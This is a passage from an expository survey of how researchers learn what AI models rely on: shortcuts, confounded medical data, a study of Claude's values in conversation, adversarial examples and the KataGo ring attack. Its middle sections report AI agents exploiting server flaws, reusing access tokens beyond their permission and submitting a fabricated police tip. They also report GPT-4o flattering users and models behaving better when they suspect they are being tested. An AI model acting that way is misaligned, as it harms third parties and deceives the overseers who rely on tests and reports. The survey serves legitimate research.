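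Researchers can ask each of these about one machine, about many machines that interact, or about machines and people together.

Nobody could answer the third and fourth questions from a network's weights, because the answers are found in markets and company histories. Observation is also the natural way to learn what a machine does, under which conditions, and how that differs between machines. But Rahwan and colleagues say researchers will still need interpretability methods to study mechanism. They also put randomised experiments, rather than observation alone, at the centre of the field, because behaviour observed outside experiments usually has several possible causes.

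### The horse detector

The field's best-known warning also comes from animal psychology. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts how a horse called Clever Hans, who seemed to understand human language, was responding to slight changes in the questioner's expression. He couldn't answer when he couldn't see the person's face. Machine-learning researchers call such a cue a shortcut. It predicts the right answer in the training data but isn't what the designers meant the model to use.

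Lapuschkin and colleagues were comparing two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs in 20 categories, when they found that one relied on a source tag to identify horses. It was a Fisher vector classifier, an older, non-neural design that summarises the statistics of small patches across a picture and passes the summary to a linear model. The other was a deep neural network that had already been trained on the much larger ImageNet.

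The researchers scored both classifiers by average precision, which is 100% if a classifier ranks every photograph of a horse above every photograph without one. The neural network scored 81.60% on horses and the older classifier 80.45%. These scores gave no sign that the two worked differently.

Heat maps revealed a difference between the two models. For the neural network, they highlighted the horse and rider. For the older classifier, on some photographs, they highlighted a source tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs in the collection had such a tag. To test whether the older classifier relied on it, the researchers erased the tag from a photograph of a horse, and the classifier no longer recognised the animal. When they pasted a tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the classifier labelled the picture "horse". Erasing the tag made almost no difference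 to the neural network's output.

Since four fifths of the horse photographs have no tag, the classifier must also have used other cues. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a program to group similar heat maps and found four patterns: a horse with its rider, hurdles and other signs of a riding competition, the tag in upright photographs, and the tag in wide ones. The same technique showed that the neural network recognised some aeroplanes partly by the strips of plain blue that software had added at the edges to make the photographs square. The researchers had missed this when they earlier looked through that network's heat maps by eye.

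They conclude that "model analysis from observations does not work", because for almost a decade nobody had noticed the tags in a widely used collection. That goes too far. The tags were visible, and anyone could have compared the classifier's results on test photographs with and without a tag, with no access to its internals. But a person would have to suspect the tag before thinking of that comparison, and the heat maps gave them a reason to suspect it.

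The researchers made some of their other findings by doing little more than watching the models. The older classifier recognised boats mainly by the water under them, and it labelled a photograph of a shipwreck on dry land "aeroplane". They also studied a network that played Breakout, a video game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. The network played better than people do, but it sometimes stalled after losing a ball late in the game. With the paddle already at the right-hand edge, it selected "move right", which left the screen unchanged, so it kept selecting the same move.

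Another network played a pinball game and scored above human level without using the flippers. It kept the ball rolling over a scoring switch indefinitely by nudging the table just gently enough to avoid a penalty. Heat maps showed that the flippers no longer influenced the network's moves, and the researchers then watched the games to see what it did instead. They argue that discovering this by observation alone would have taken many more games, since a viewer can't easily tell a player who ignores the flippers from one who hasn't needed them yet.

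### Pneumonia at three hospitals

A test set usually comes from the same source as the training data, as it did for the horses. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, examined what happens when the two sources differ. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in the United States, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained one network on NIH X-rays, one on Mount Sinai's and one on both, then tested each on X-rays it hadn't seen.

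The results below are AUCs. An AUC is the chance that the network gives a higher pneumonia score to a random X-ray with pneumonia than to a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai together | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
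| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Each of the first two networks did worse at the other's hospital than at its own. Their drops in Indiana were small enough to be due to chance, but the third network's drop, from 0.931 to 0.815, was too large to be due to chance. In total, three of the five comparisons showed a clear drop.

The network trained on both collections did no better at NIH or at Mount Sinai than the networks trained on only one, but it scored far higher, 0.931, on the two sets of X-rays together. This is because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed pneumonia and only 1.2% of NIH's did. About 91% of the pneumonia cases in the combined set therefore came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the X-rays without pneumonia came from NIH.

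A rule could ignore the lungs and give every Mount Sinai X-ray a higher score than every NIH one. It would order a pair correctly whenever the pneumonia case is from Mount Sinai and the other X-ray is from NIH, which happens in 0.91 × 0.80, or about 73%, of pairs. In another 25%, both X-rays come from the same hospital and tie, which counts as half, so the AUC is about 0.73 + 0.13 = 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule, higher than any of their networks achieved at a single hospital.

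A network can use the rule only if it can detect where an X-ray comes from. The researchers trained a separate network to identify the hospital, and it was right for 99.95% of the NIH X-rays and 99.98% of Mount Sinai's. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right, but most regions of an X-ray were enough on their own to identify the hospital. Another network separated Mount Sinai's wards from its emergency department without a mistake. When the researchers looked at the images, they found that the wards and the emergency department used scanners from different manufacturers and that the emergency department's images were stored with light and dark reversed.

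This shows that X-rays carry information about the hospital, but not that the pneumonia network used it. To test that, Zech and colleagues built new training sets, each with 10,000 patients from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai. Every set had pneumonia in 5% of patients overall, but the rate at each hospital varied. When the rate was 5% at both, the trained network scored 0.739 on new X-rays from the same two hospitals and 0.732 on X-rays from Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the network scored 0.899 at those two hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. Reversing the imbalance gave 0.849 and 0.683. The better the hospital predicted pneumonia, the more the score at the training hospitals overstated how well the network would perform elsewhere.

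Observation thus showed what a prospective buyer most needs to know, that the system's advertised score might not hold in their hospital. The researchers could discover this by testing it on X-rays from elsewhere, without looking inside the network. To find out why, they had to control the network's training data, which a buyer can't do.

These experiments don't separate some of the causes. Mount Sinai's labels counted an X-ray as positive whenever the radiologist's report raised pneumonia as a possibility, so a network tested at a different hospital was also tested against a different definition of the disease. Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so its scores are imprecise, with a range of 0.745 to 0.885 for the third network. That network had the highest score of the three in Indiana, which suggests that pooling the data did no harm there and mainly made the home score misleading.

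This kind of drop can also happen within a single institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, trained a network to recognise COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.76 on the first collection of patients and 0.67 on a second collection there, which continued almost a year longer.

### What Claude values in conversation

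An observer can count an image classifier's mistakes because each picture has a right answer, but many questions people ask a language model don't have one. When a student asks for career advice, for example, the model has to give some weight to money, family and enjoyment, and an observer can only record which considerations appear in its answer.

Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, did this for Anthropic's Claude. They drew a random sample of 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025, about nine in ten of them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and kept the 308,210 in which the answers depended more on judgement than on fact. To protect users' privacy, Claude models rather than people read the conversations. The models noted the task, any values the user had stated, and any values that Claude's replies expressed or implied. For instance, if a user complains that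 a job doesn't match its description and Claude suggests reshaping the role, the label might be "personal agency".

The researchers define a value as any consideration about what is good or right that appears to influence a reply. They treat it as a pattern in the output and make no claim about what goes on inside the model. They found 3,307 different values. The most common were helpfulness, in 23.4% of the conversations, professionalism (22.9%), transparency (17.4%), clarity (16.6%) and thoroughness (14.3%). Claude supported the user's values strongly or mildly in 42.7% of conversations and resisted them in 5.4%. It resisted strongly mostly when users wanted something harmful or unethical, and it was then more likely to state its principles explicitly.

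Other values depended on the subject. To find these, Huang and colleagues compared the number of times a value and a task occurred together, $O$, with the number $E$ they would expect if the two were unrelated:

$$r = \frac{O - E}{\sqrt{E\,(1 - p_v)(1 - p_t)}}$$

Here $p_v$ and $p_t$ are the shares of the value and the task in the whole table. Suppose that 2% of 10,000 conversations mention "healthy boundaries" and 5% are about relationships. By chance, 10 would do both. If 40 do, $r$ is 30 divided by 3.05, or 9.8. The researchers required an $r$ of at least 4.33, a strict limit because they were testing many pairs. In their data, "healthy boundaries" stood out in relationship advice, and "historical accuracy" stood out in discussions of controversial events, with an $r$ of 24.55.

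They use the size of $r$ to say which links are stronger, but $r$ also grows with the amount of data. Ten times as many conversations in the same proportions would raise the $r$ of 9.8 to 31. So although a large $r$ is good evidence that a link exists, it is a poor measure of how much the subject changes what Claude writes.

The study's weakest point is that Claude models labelled Claude's own conversations. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained to be helpful may be inclined to find helpfulness. Human reviewers judged the labels accurate 98.8% of the time, which makes gross errors unlikely. This is weaker evidence against a bias that the reviewers might share, because "helpfulness" accurately describes almost any competent reply.

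Small error rates also matter more when the behaviour is rare. The study found a few undesirable values, such as "dominance" and "amorality", most of them in about 0.01% of the 308,210 conversations, or roughly 30. If the labelling model wrongly attached such a label to even one conversation in a thousand, it would produce about 300 false cases, far more than the real ones. The researchers used these labels as leads. They found that the values clustered in particular tasks, suspected that users had found ways around Claude's restrictions, and passed the cases to Anthropic's safety teams.

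Claude also tended to repeat the user's values. When the user expressed a value, Claude expressed the same one in about a fifth of the exchanges where it was supportive and 1.2% of those where it strongly resisted. Huang and colleagues leave open whether this repetition was appropriate or flattery. A user who asks for help with an honest letter should probably get a reply that values honesty, but a model that flatters people would produce the same statistic.

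### The flattering update to GPT-4o

Two months after that sample, on 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version did flatter people. It also endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that users objected. By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear enough for OpenAI to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began to restore the earlier version.

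OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through. The company had run its usual test questions, with generally good results, and had checked for dangerous answers. It had also run an A/B test, in which it gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of users on the old one. Users seemed to like the new version. None of the tests used to decide on a release measured flattery. Some of the experienced staff who try out each new model by hand said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the figures and released the update.

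The A/B test shows that watching a model in real use doesn't expose every problem. It measured, among other things, how often people clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down and which of two answers they preferred. But the update had also changed training to reward the model for thumbs-up clicks, and a model trained to please people will naturally do well on a test of whether they are pleased. OpenAI needed to measure something else in the same conversations, such as how often the model agreed with a plan it should have questioned.

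OpenAI is more tentative about the cause. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In the later account, it added that several changes, each of which had looked useful alone, may together have weakened the part of training that had kept flattery in check. Because OpenAI introduced all the changes together, nobody could separate their effects by watching the finished model. That would require training versions that each leave out one change, much as Zech and colleagues varied one property of their training sets.

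### Claude on live websites

Language models now also open web pages, run programs and fill in forms. Developers keep transcripts of this work, and on 9 October 2026 Anthropic reported what it had found in its own. According to Ghaffary, in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* (2026), the company described four kinds of unintended behaviour by Claude, including exploiting software flaws to run commands, submitting forms it should have left alone and getting around limits on access to public data. Some of the websites involved belonged to government agencies.

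Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that in one test, a model called Claude Mythos Preview ran into an error while using a university's public analysis tool. It found a script on the university's server that returned any requested file, and used it to read the script's own code. The code had a flaw that let the model run commands, which it used to finish its calculation. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 took access tokens from a file that a local government's map sends to every visitor's browser and used them to reach data that normally costs money. Anthropic describes most of the cases as persistence, meaning that Claude worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped.

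The case that drew the most attention involved a cheaper model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which had instructions to carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. The model filled in the police department's tip form, wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description, and submitted the form. The page didn't describe a suspect. The police system marked the tip as spam.

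These were mostly tests and some use by Anthropic's own staff, not customers' conversations. But the websites were real and the tests weren't designed to provoke this behaviour, so the results were closer to ordinary use than to an attack. Nobody had listed inventing a witness statement as something to test for, and people found it by reading the records.

A transcript is useful as evidence only once a person or program looks for the right thing in it, which may happen late. Haiku sent its tip on 18 July, and Anthropic found it 72 days later, on 28 September. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* (2026) reports that the company began its review in July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment and hacked another company. By the end of July, the review had found three cases in which Claude gained unauthorised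 access to other organisations' systems, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

Each incident proves that a model can behave this way. To estimate how often it does, we would also have to count the times a model met a similar obstacle and stopped, which leave much less of a trace. The transcripts are even weaker evidence of why a model acted as it did. Search Engine Journal reports that, judging by the transcript, Anthropic thinks Haiku was making up sample content and wasn't trying to deceive anyone. That fits its instructions. But a transcript contains only what the model wrote and did, and when Claude explained how it had added 36 and 59, its explanation didn't match the steps that researchers traced inside it. A more direct check would be to give Haiku a copy of the same page many times, sometimes stating clearly that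 real detectives will read the form, and see whether it still sends the tip.

### Rare cases, mixed causes and recognised tests

Observation works badly for rare events. The $3/N$ rule for clean test runs limits what an observer can rule out, and catching a rare event that does occur is just as hard. If a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of ten million, a random sample of 700,000, as large as the one Huang and colleagues started with, has about a 7% chance of containing even one example. A service that handles 100 million conversations a week would still produce about ten. Privacy protections make this harder. Huang and colleagues discarded anything that only one or a few conversations had in common, because it might identify someone, and a new kind of failure would at first appear in only a few conversations.

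Observers can find more cases with a targeted search than by sampling at random. Anthropic's safety teams followed up a few suspicious clusters, and a company can have a program search all its transcripts for specific actions, such as submitting a form. But neither approach shows how common the cases are.

A more basic difficulty is that possible causes occur together, and more data of the same kind doesn't separate them. The tag appeared with horses, the hospital was correlated with pneumonia, and several changes in training coincided with flattery. The same problem arises in conversations. If Claude mentions healthy boundaries more often when people ask about relationships, the subject might prompt it, or the users might bring up boundaries first. Huang and colleagues note that their method doesn't record whether the user or Claude expressed a value first. Separating the causes requires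 changing one thing while holding the rest fixed, which is why Rahwan and colleagues wanted experiments as well as field observations.

A third objection applies to tests more than to observation of real use. Barez and colleagues warn that a model may behave better in a test if it can tell that it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of ordinary conversations, recognises nine tests out of ten, and never misbehaves in the tests it recognises. Testers will measure a rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the true one, and running more tests of the same kind will make them more confident in the wrong figure.

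There is some evidence that this happens. In a report quoted on the news pages of the broker Upstox, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote explicitly about whether it was being trained or evaluated. Anthropic found a "moderate effect" on the model's behaviour when the model suspected it was being watched, generally towards following safety expectations more closely. Anthropic didn't think this had hidden any important problem, partly because it had also looked inside the model and watched it in trial use on real tasks.

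Watching real use is a sensible remedy because it will expose a model that behaves well only in tests. It would fail if the model also came to treat ordinary requests as possible tests, but the model would then presumably behave well in ordinary use too, at least until it had strong evidence that nobody was watching. Safety measures can make tests less realistic. After the incidents on live websites, Anthropic cut off its internal tests from the live internet and moved some of them to offline copies. This protects other people's servers, but it also makes the tests less like the work the model will do later, and possibly easier to recognise.

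The best argument for observation is that a test can include only situations that somebody has thought of. Researchers wrote the HANS sentences because they already suspected that language models were matching words. Nobody at OpenAI had written a release test for flattery, and the company says one of its biggest lessons was how many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it hadn't seen as much of a year earlier. Studying the model's weights would not have uncovered that, because it is a fact about the users. Nor would studying a model's weights have shown that the emergency department stored its X-rays with light and dark reversed.

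The drawback is that somebody has to use the model first. Huang and colleagues point out that their method can't examine a model before its release, and ChatGPT's users got several days of bad advice before OpenAI withdrew the update. OpenAI responded by planning an extra stage in which volunteers try some new versions early and report directly to the company. But volunteers who know they are testing a new model may well not ask it the things that people ask in private.

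## Attacks as evidence of what a model relies on

An attacker can find a model's mistakes without waiting for users to run into them, and the inputs that cause those mistakes can be evidence of which features the model relies on. Some attacks also show why the model fails, while others show only where.

### Many small changes that add up

Adversarial examples are easiest to understand in a linear model. Suppose a horse classifier takes a greyscale photograph of 100 by 100 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. It multiplies the brightness of each of the 10,000 pixels by that pixel's weight and adds up the results to get a score. Half the weights are +0.01 and half are −0.01, and a positive score means "horse". One photograph scores 0.6.

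An attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by only 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, but 10,000 of them lower it by 1, so the photograph now scores −0.4 and the model no longer recognises the horse. No pixel has changed by more than 1% of its range, which a person would hardly notice. If she had instead brightened or darkened each pixel at random, most of the changes would have cancelled out, and the score would typically have moved by 0.0001 × √10,000 = 0.01, a hundred times less. Someone who tests the model with random noise will therefore probably find nothing wrong.

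Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave this explanation in general form. If the model has weights $w$ and the attacker adds a change $\eta$ to the input $x$, the new score is

$$w\cdot(x+\eta) = w\cdot x + w\cdot\eta$$

If she can change each pixel by at most $\epsilon$, she raises the score most by choosing $\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, and lowers it most by choosing the negative of that. Either way, the score moves by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average absolute value of the weights and $n$ is the number of pixels. If a picture had four times as many pixels and $m$ stayed the same, she could move the score four times as far under the same limit.

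They tried this on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Shifting every pixel by 0.25 in the most damaging direction raised the error rate to 99%. The shift is large, but people can still read the digits easily.

A deep network has no single list of weights to follow, so the attacker uses the sign of the error's gradient at each pixel. Goodfellow and his co-authors moved each pixel of a panda photograph one step of 0.007 in that direction, and InceptionV1, the network that contains unit 4e:55, labelled the result "gibbon". They argued that deep networks are vulnerable because designers build them from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train.

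*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that argument directly. When a network's units set negative values to zero, its output is made of pieces that are each exactly linear. The researchers could therefore find every piece on the straight line from a photograph to its adversarial version. The line crossed many pieces, significantly more than a line in a random direction. So the network isn't linear near the photograph, contrary to the assumption behind the explanation. The simple arithmetic may still be roughly right, since the output can rise steadily across many short pieces, but it can't fully account for adversarial examples.

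Even for a linear model, explaining why the attack works doesn't explain what the model has learned. Goodfellow and colleagues printed the pattern that most damaged such a model's classification of 3s and 7s, and people couldn't readily see what it had to do with either digit.

### Training on labels that look wrong

Networks may be vulnerable because they use patterns that people can't see but that do predict the right answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, made this case with an unusual experiment. They began with a definition. Let $y$ be +1 for a horse and −1 for a camel, and let $f(x)$ be the value of some feature of the photograph, adjusted so that it averages zero over the whole collection. The feature is useful if

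$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] > 0$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over photographs. It is robust if it remains useful after an attacker has made the worst small change $\delta$ that the rules allow:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_\delta\, y f(x+\delta)\big] > 0$$

Suppose the animal's outline gives an average score of 1 for the correct animal, and a permitted change can shift that by at most 0.1, so the outline is still useful at 0.9. A faint texture in the coat gives an average score of 0.3, but a permitted change can shift it by 0.5. An attacker can therefore push it to −0.2, where it counts towards the wrong animal. Ordinary training doesn't distinguish between the two features, because both help to reduce the error.

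To find out whether networks really use features like the faint texture, the researchers built a training set in which nothing else could help:

1. They trained a network in the normal way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories.
2. For each training photograph they picked a new category, either at random or by a fixed rule, under which every dog, say, became a cat.
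3. They altered the pixels very slightly until the network put the photograph in the new category.
4. They labelled the altered photograph with that category. To a person, the set now consisted of ordinary photographs with the wrong labels.
5. They trained a new network on this set alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

They repeated the experiment on a version of ImageNet grouped into a few broad categories.

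| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random categories | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, categories by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Under the fixed rule, every altered photograph labelled "cat" visibly shows a dog, so a network that learned from the visible animal would call real dogs cats and score close to zero. The new network got 43.7% right on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%. It must therefore have learned to recognise cats from the only other thing those photographs shared, which was the slight alteration that had made the first network answer "cat". Real photographs of cats must contain something like that alteration too, or the new network would not have recognised them.

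An adversarial photograph shows only that some small change can flip the answer, while the second network's score shows that at least some of these changes consist of patterns that help with ordinary photographs. This also explains why an attack designed for one network often fools others, since networks trained on similar photographs are likely to learn similar invisible patterns. Of five network designs trained on the altered set, those that learned most from it were also the ones that the original attacks fooled most often.

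Ilyas and colleagues also concluded that an explanation gained by inspecting a model can't be both faithful to the model and meaningful to people as long as the model relies on patterns that people can't perceive. That is probably too strong for every explanation, since one can truthfully report that a model uses a texture people can't see. But it is a good reason to be cautious about heat maps. A map that highlights a horse may be right about which pixels matter, but a viewer will naturally assume that the network relies on the same features of the horse that she does.

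### Bugs and leaks

Eric Wallace argued, in one of a set of replies published by the journal *Distill*, that the second network was learning from the first. The first had trained on correct labels, and its answers determined the alterations, so knowledge could pass from one to the other. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, answered that this restated their own hypothesis. The alterations could pass on knowledge about cats only if they contained features that help to recognise cats. If the alterations had just exploited a quirk of the first network, the second would have learned the quirk and failed on real photographs.

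Another worry was that the small alterations might contain faint traces of visible features, such as an ear. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested this by training a simple classifier on the altered sets using only features he could prove were robust. After training on the random-category set, it classified 23.5% of the test photographs correctly, so leaks explain part of the earlier result for that set. After training on the fixed-rule set, it scored 6.81%, which is below chance. The fixed-rule set's CIFAR-10 score, though the lower of the two, is therefore the better evidence.

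The most important reply, Nakkiran's *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), produced a counterexample. Nakkiran looked for alterations that would fool one network but not ten others trained on the same photographs from different random starting weights. If an alteration contained a generally useful pattern, the other ten should have responded to it too, so this method tended to avoid such patterns.

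The attacks fooled their target 98.6% of the time but fooled a newly trained network in the same way only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary attacks of the same strength. He then repeated the experiment, wrongly labelling each photograph as the next category on the list. A network trained on his photographs got only 2.5% of normal test photographs right, compared with 23.7% for one trained on ordinary adversarial photographs. It had learned from the visible animals, so it put 75.9% of the test photographs in the next category.

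Nakkiran also built a case with no hidden patterns. The task was to tell black images from white ones, with a little noise in the pixels and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple rule based on overall brightness would withstand a change of 0.9 to every pixel. But a network trained until it had memorised nearly all 10,000 examples, including the mislabelled ones, gave a different answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. The network had been robust after one pass through the examples. The cause of the vulnerability is clear because he could produce or avoid it by changing the training.

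Engstrom and his co-authors accepted these results and said they had never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features. Some come from defects in the network, and which kind an attacker finds depends on how she searches. She therefore can't tell from a single adversarial photograph whether the network relies on a real pattern or has a defect. She can find out more by checking whether the attack fools other networks and whether a new network can learn anything from it.

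### Patterns that the processing creates

The philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples Requires a Theory of Artefacts for Deep Learning*, argued that the debate had left out the possibility that a pattern is an artefact, rather than a real property of the photographs or random noise. An artefact is something systematic that arises when an instrument interacts with the world. For example, a train's horn seems to drop in pitch as the train passes, although the horn itself doesn't change. This Doppler effect will mislead listeners who don't know about it, but those who do can use it to work out the train's speed.

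His closest comparison comes from signal processing. Engineers often approximate a signal by adding up smooth waves. If the signal jumps suddenly, the sum overshoots at the jump. Adding more waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump but never removes it. The overshoot reliably shows where the jump is, which could help someone time a heartbeat, but it gives the wrong value for the signal there, which could lead to a serious mistake in setting a pacemaker's voltage.

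Accuracy on test photographs doesn't show whether the invisible patterns are artefacts, since an artefact can also predict the right answer. Buckner recommends analysing the same data with many different kinds of network and trusting a pattern more if it keeps turning up. Ordinary attacks often fool networks of other designs, but this is only modest evidence that the patterns are real, because those networks share much of their construction and nearly all of their training method. He also warns against dismissing a pattern as an artefact because people can't see it. Some birds, for example, have four kinds of colour receptor and can see real markings on each other's feathers that are invisible to most of us.

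### Features that interfere with one another

More recent work tries to find the cause inside the network. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that attacks exploit the interference that arises when a network stores more features than it has units. Suppose a feature overlaps with 50 others by 0.1 each. On an ordinary photograph few of them are active, so the interference is small. An attacker can activate all 50 by just 0.1 each, and the feature then appears to be active at

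$$\sum_i \delta_i \epsilon_i = 50 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.5$$

where $\delta_i$ is the activation she adds to each neighbour and $\epsilon_i$ is its overlap with the target. This is the sum from the linear classifier again, with features in place of pixels, and the attacker can repeat it at every layer.

The researchers tested the idea on small artificial networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 units and then recover them. The rarer each feature was in the training data, the more features the networks stored and the easier they were to attack, except that vulnerability dipped when features shared units in opposite pairs. Causation also ran the other way, since adversarial training, which mixes attacked examples into the training data, made the networks store fewer features for the same data. Ordinary networks had about twice as much interference as adversarially trained ones.

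In ResNet18, a real image network, Gorton and Lewis could test only the second direction, whether training a network to resist attacks reduces superposition, because nobody knows how to set the amount of superposition in such a network. They couldn't measure superposition directly either, so they trained sparse autoencoders on the activations and treated better reconstruction as a sign of less superposition. Activations were consistently easier to reconstruct in versions of the network trained to resist stronger attacks. Gorton and Lewis say they can't think of another explanation, but acknowledge that superposition may not be the only cause.

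Superposition can't be the only cause of vulnerability to attack. The linear classifier of 3s and 7s has no hidden units, so it can't have superposition, yet an attack raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. And if Cammarata is right to reject superposition as an account of InceptionV1, something else must explain much of that network's vulnerability.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects the theory with that of Ilyas and colleagues. It proposes that adversarial training makes a network give up its non-robust features, so it has fewer features to store and less need for superposition. On artificial data, where the researchers knew which features were robust, the network dropped exactly the non-robust ones. This makes the two theories compatible, but it also weakens the evidence from ResNet18, because superposition need not have caused the vulnerability if dropping non-robust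 features both reduces superposition and makes a network more robust.

*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) takes the moderate view that several factors contribute and that interference determines which small changes do the most damage. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates attacks that use non-robust features from what it calls adversarial bugs, which don't use them directly. It confirms that networks learn from photographs whose labels look wrong, but it weakens another result from 2019. Ilyas and colleagues had also built a training set that kept only robust features, and networks trained on it in the ordinary way resisted attacks to some extent. When the 2026 paper tested such a network with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, it classified only 2.0% of attacked photographs correctly, compared with 61.6% for adversarial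 training, so cleaning up the data apparently protects a network much less than training it against attacks.

### Testing a unit's label with attacks

Attacks can also test people's descriptions of single units. In *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, Dong, Su and colleagues (2017) made ten adversarial versions of each of the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set. They then compared the real and adversarial photographs that most strongly activated each unit. In an image network called VGG-16, one unit's top real photographs all showed the heads of birds. Its top adversarial photographs showed many kinds of objects, most of which the network had misclassified as birds. The unit stayed inactive for adversarial photographs that did show birds.

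The researchers concluded that such units don't truly detect objects or their parts. That follows if "detect" means responding whenever, and only when, a bird's head is present. But an attack that makes a network answer "bird" has to change the activations that lead to that answer, so it would be odd if units that count as evidence for birds didn't respond. Such a unit could be responding to an invisible pattern that occurs in real birds and that the attack adds to other pictures. The experiment shows that the simple label "bird-head detector" is wrong, but it doesn't show what the unit responds to instead.

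### The ring that beats KataGo

Invisible changes to pixels reveal little about which concepts a model lacks. An attack on KataGo, a Go program, was much easier to interpret. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo learned mostly by playing against itself and is far stronger than any human.

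Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. An early version won by getting KataGo to end the game too soon under one strict scoring rule, which some Go players dismissed as a technicality. A later version won without relying on that rule. It leads KataGo to build a ring-shaped group around some of the attacker's stones, then gradually surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo's estimated chance of winning stays high until it is too late to save the group. The attacking program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though amateurs can beat it.

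People could understand and use the strategy. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the researchers, learned it and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The attack also worked on other Go programs that had never been its target.

KataGo had played brilliantly in millions of games, but they hadn't revealed that it misjudges ring-shaped groups, because good players rarely build them. The attack disproved the belief that KataGo had a general grasp of when a group is in danger. It also identified the kind of position that causes the errors, which is far more informative than a list of altered pixels. But it didn't explain what goes wrong in the network. David Wu, who created KataGo, has suggested that the network passes information about a group from stone to stone, and that on a ring the information comes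 back around and gets counted twice. Winning more games with the same attack can't confirm this hypothesis about the mechanism.

Attempts to fix the problem provide some indirect evidence. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) examined three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* KataGo's developers had added ring positions to its training, but a newly trained attacker beat that version in 91% of games. The researchers then trained KataGo against a succession of attackers, and a new one still won 81% of games. They also replaced its convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. An attacker beat that version in 78% of games. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring.

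The last result makes it unlikely that convolution alone is the cause. The cause may be training by self-play, which seldom produces such positions, or something that both kinds of network learn about groups. The program trained with the first defence mostly failed against new arrangements of the same trick, which suggests that it hadn't learned the general rule from its extra training positions.

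### Directions through Manhattan

A model can also appear to have learned a map when it has learned something less reliable. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on taxi journeys in Manhattan, each given as a starting point, a destination and a series of turn-by-turn directions. The model never saw a map, but almost every turn it proposed was legal, and a probe could identify the current intersection from its activations more than 90% of the time.

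The researchers then forced the model to take detours by occasionally replacing its chosen turn with another legal one and letting it continue from there. For a model trained on the shortest routes, detours at 1% of moves cut the share of valid journeys from nearly 100% to about two thirds, whereas a driver who knew the street map would find another way.

They also worked out which streets the model's directions implied. The resulting map contained streets that don't exist, some of which would have to pass over others to connect distant intersections. To find the source of the trouble, they used a basic property of maps. If two routes $s$ and $s'$ lead to the same intersection, and the destination is the same, then any further series of moves $c$ must be possible after both or after neither:

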